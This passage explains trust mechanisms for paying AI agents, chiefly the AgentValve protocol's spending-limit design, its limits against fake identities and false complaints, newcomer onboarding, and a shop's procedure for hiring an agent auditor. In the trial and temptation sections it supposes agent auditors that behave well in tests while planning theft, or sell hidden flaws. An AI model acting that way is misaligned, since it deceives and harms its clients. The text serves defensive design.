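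The limits a client can use depend on where it meets the agent. Reid and colleagues distinguish shared environments with agreed rules from open ones with no central authority. A marketplace can enforce escrow and deposits for its members. On the open internet, the shop may have to rely on limits it can impose alone, such as withholding its live keys.

### AgentValve: trust as a spending limit

The cut bound limits the score of each fake identity, but as the previous section explained, an attacker can still use one careless endorsement again and again through different fakes. *AgentValve*, a paper by Zhang, Luo and Kate from October 2026, closes this gap by turning trust into a spending limit that all of an attacker's identities share. Each link in the network has a capacity in a single currency, such as a digital dollar. A payment proceeds as follows:

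1. The buyer finds one or more chains of trust to the provider with enough unused capacity for the payment. Anyone can run the search.
2. A contract on the blockchain checks the chains. If they are valid, it pays the provider and reserves the amount on every link, all in one step.
3. If the buyer reports good service, the contract frees the capacity and adds the amount of the payment to the buyer's direct trust in the provider.
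4. If the buyer is neutral or does not report by the deadline, the contract only frees the capacity.
5. If the buyer reports bad service, the contract permanently removes the reserved capacity from every link in the chain.

Suppose a consultancy has mistakenly extended $500 of trust to an attacker with 100 fake providers. A first payment of $500 to one fake reserves the whole link, so no other fake can receive money through it. If the buyer complains, the link's capacity is gone for good. At any moment,

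payments at risk ≤ total capacity of links from honest members to the attacker.

The left side covers payments that buyers have not yet rated and any further payments the network would allow. Adding more fakes does not raise the limit. The protocol limits losses but does not refund anyone, because the provider gets the money immediately.

AgentValve was tested on five groups in a network built from Ethereum transactions, with up to 10,000 fake identities added to each. Under two simple global scoring rules, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of fakes, but with AgentValve it stayed at the original limit. This confirms that the software follows the theorem, but it does not show how well the protocol would work among real buyers.

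The limit also applies only at one moment. A provider can raise it by doing honest work, since each well-rated payment adds its full amount to the buyer's trust. If the limit starts at $100 and the buyer always pays the maximum and is always satisfied, it reaches $102,400 after ten payments. If nobody notices a fraud before the deadline, the contract frees the capacity and the attacker can use it again. Zhang, Luo and Kate acknowledge both weaknesses and suggest that different services may need different deadlines. A security audit, for example, would need a very long one.

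Like EigenTrust, the protocol depends on honest starting members, called TrustRoots, whose links supply the network's initial trust. The theorem assumes that nobody corrupts them, and participants in an open market would have to agree on whom to choose.

Honest members lose some business because of this protection. The Ethereum network had 1,055 agent owners, and chains of links connected fewer than 2% of the possible pairs. In a test on 100 connected pairs, the network could carry at most half of the payments, even though none was larger than about $12 and the limits on chain length were generous. Simulated networks with more links carried nearly all payments. Every past Ethereum transfer was also treated as a satisfied purchase, so a real network might start with less trust than the one tested.

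Admitting a payment between a buyer and a provider with a direct link costs $0.04 to $0.21 and takes about three times as much computation as an ordinary transfer. At the same prices, a payment split over eight chains of eight links each would cost about $0.67 to $3.36. Reporting the outcome costs extra. These fees would hardly matter for a $2,000 audit, but they are far too high for the typical agent payment of about one cent.

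### When the buyer is lying

A rule that punishes providers after complaints gives dishonest buyers a weapon. Under AgentValve, a false complaint destroys capacity on every link it touches, including links between honest members. To reach those links, however, an attacker needs a link of its own to an honest provider, which it can create only by paying that provider and reporting good service. Each complaint uses up this link as well. If chains have at most H links, every dollar paid to honest members can destroy at most

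H − 1

dollars of trust between them. With a maximum of six links, that is $5 per dollar.

In tests on the Ethereum network, five selected attackers destroyed an average of $0.50 to $3.60 for each dollar they spent, depending on the permitted path length. In a specially built network, the damage reached the theoretical maximum of $15 per dollar with 16 links. The attacker does not necessarily lose the dollar, because it receives the service it paid for and might later get a refund. The dollar amounts can also understate the damage. Removing the most important link from the Ethereum network cut off 12% of the pairs that could previously reach each other.

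An attacker can also block chains without complaining, by making payments and never rating them. Each unrated payment blocks its chain until the deadline, after which the attacker can block it again. The paper suggests using shorter chains and limiting how many open payments a little-trusted buyer can have, but it does not test either remedy against this attack.

Many false complaints are honest mistakes. Yang and colleagues compared penalty rules in a market where satisfied buyers occasionally complained in error. Rules that penalised every complaint cost honest sellers 4% to 11% of their sales. The authors' own rule ignores complaints up to a threshold τ, set somewhat above the normal rate of mistakes:

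penalty = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

Here D is the share of buyers who complain, r is the seller's reputation, c sets the overall severity of the penalty, and λ makes it harsher for trusted sellers. With the threshold τ set at 7.5%, honest sellers lost no sales. A careful cheat could stay just below the threshold, but in the paper's calculations this caused little harm unless complaints became almost useless as evidence.

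Malicious complaints from a competitor are harder to deal with. If a seller makes 100 sales and five buyers complain by mistake, three malicious complaints are enough to cross the threshold. The paper leaves colluding merchants to future work. A threshold suits routine complaints about quality, but reports of theft need separate treatment, as they do under robust averages. Those reports should include proof of payment and evidence of the harm.

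### Letting newcomers in

These limits restrict agents without a record the most. Someone has to either take the first risk on a new agent or make the agent pay for that risk, and each method gives some new agents an advantage over others.

Trial jobs let a newcomer show what it can do. Chishti and colleagues suggest isolated test environments and demonstration tasks, though they say nobody has yet found the best balance between protecting clients and admitting newcomers. A trial on a copy of old code with planted flaws can expose an incompetent auditor with little effort, because an agent that misses most of the easy flaws fails at once. It reveals much less about honesty, since an agent that means to steal later will behave well in the trial. If clients expect many unpaid trials, well-funded entrants can afford more of them, while established agents need none. Paying for trials would reduce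 that advantage.

Deposits favour wealthy companies more directly. A large company might lose 5% a year on money it ties up, while a small one borrows at 20%. A $20,000 deposit costs the large company $1,000 a year and the small one $4,000, even if both are honest. Clients can make this fairer by starting with small jobs that need small deposits and returning the money promptly.

A sponsor, such as an established auditor, can take the risk instead by vouching for a newcomer and promising to pay if the newcomer cheats. This helps a capable newcomer with little money, but only if it knows a sponsor. Established auditors also have little reason to help future competitors, and they may charge heavily. A marketplace is probably a better sponsor, because it earns fees from new agents and benefits when they compete with old ones.

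In AgentValve, a new provider pays a nonrefundable fee, and a sponsor called a TrustRoot gives it the same amount of trust, up to a fixed budget. An attacker who pays $100 can therefore steal $100 the first time and gain nothing. An honest newcomer also loses the $100, which is a version of the dues that Friedman and Resnick found hard to avoid. New buyers have an easier start because they can make a first payment through a TrustRoot that already trusts the provider.

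### The shop's decision

For the shop, these considerations lead to the following procedure. The amounts are examples.

1. **Estimate the worst loss.** The audit costs $2,000, but a flaw in the live checkout could cost $500,000. The shop should decide what loss it could survive before it looks at any scores.
2. **Reduce that loss.** The auditor gets a copy of the code without live keys or real card numbers. For the first month, only 4% of orders go through the new checkout. If losses are proportional to orders, the worst case falls to $20,000.
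3. **Count the relevant jobs.** Eight of the candidate's nine credentials describe jobs. Even if all eight used the current model and none had a serious failure, a failure rate of 31% remains possible. At that rate, the average loss would be about $6,200. The shop should go ahead only if it could bear the full $20,000.
4. **Consider the temptation.** If the candidate earns $300 per audit and d = 0.95, its future work is worth $5,700. A criminal might pay $15,000 for a hidden flaw. A $10,000 deposit would make up the difference, provided that the candidate expects to lose both the deposit and its future work if it sells the flaw. Since a sale is hard to prove, the contract could make the deposit payable for any missed flaw of an agreed type, though honest auditors would then charge more.
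5. **Buy a second opinion where it matters most.** Another auditor, chosen by the shop and using a different model, should examine the code that sets prices and handles card data.
6. **Keep part of the fee back.** The shop pays for confirmed flaws immediately and the rest after 90 days. It then signs a credential that includes anything discovered in the meantime.
7. **Increase the exposure slowly.** If the first month goes well, the shop can send 20% of orders through the new code, and later all of them. Before each increase, it should check again whether it could bear the new worst case. If it could not, it should keep the old checkout running, however good the candidate's record is.
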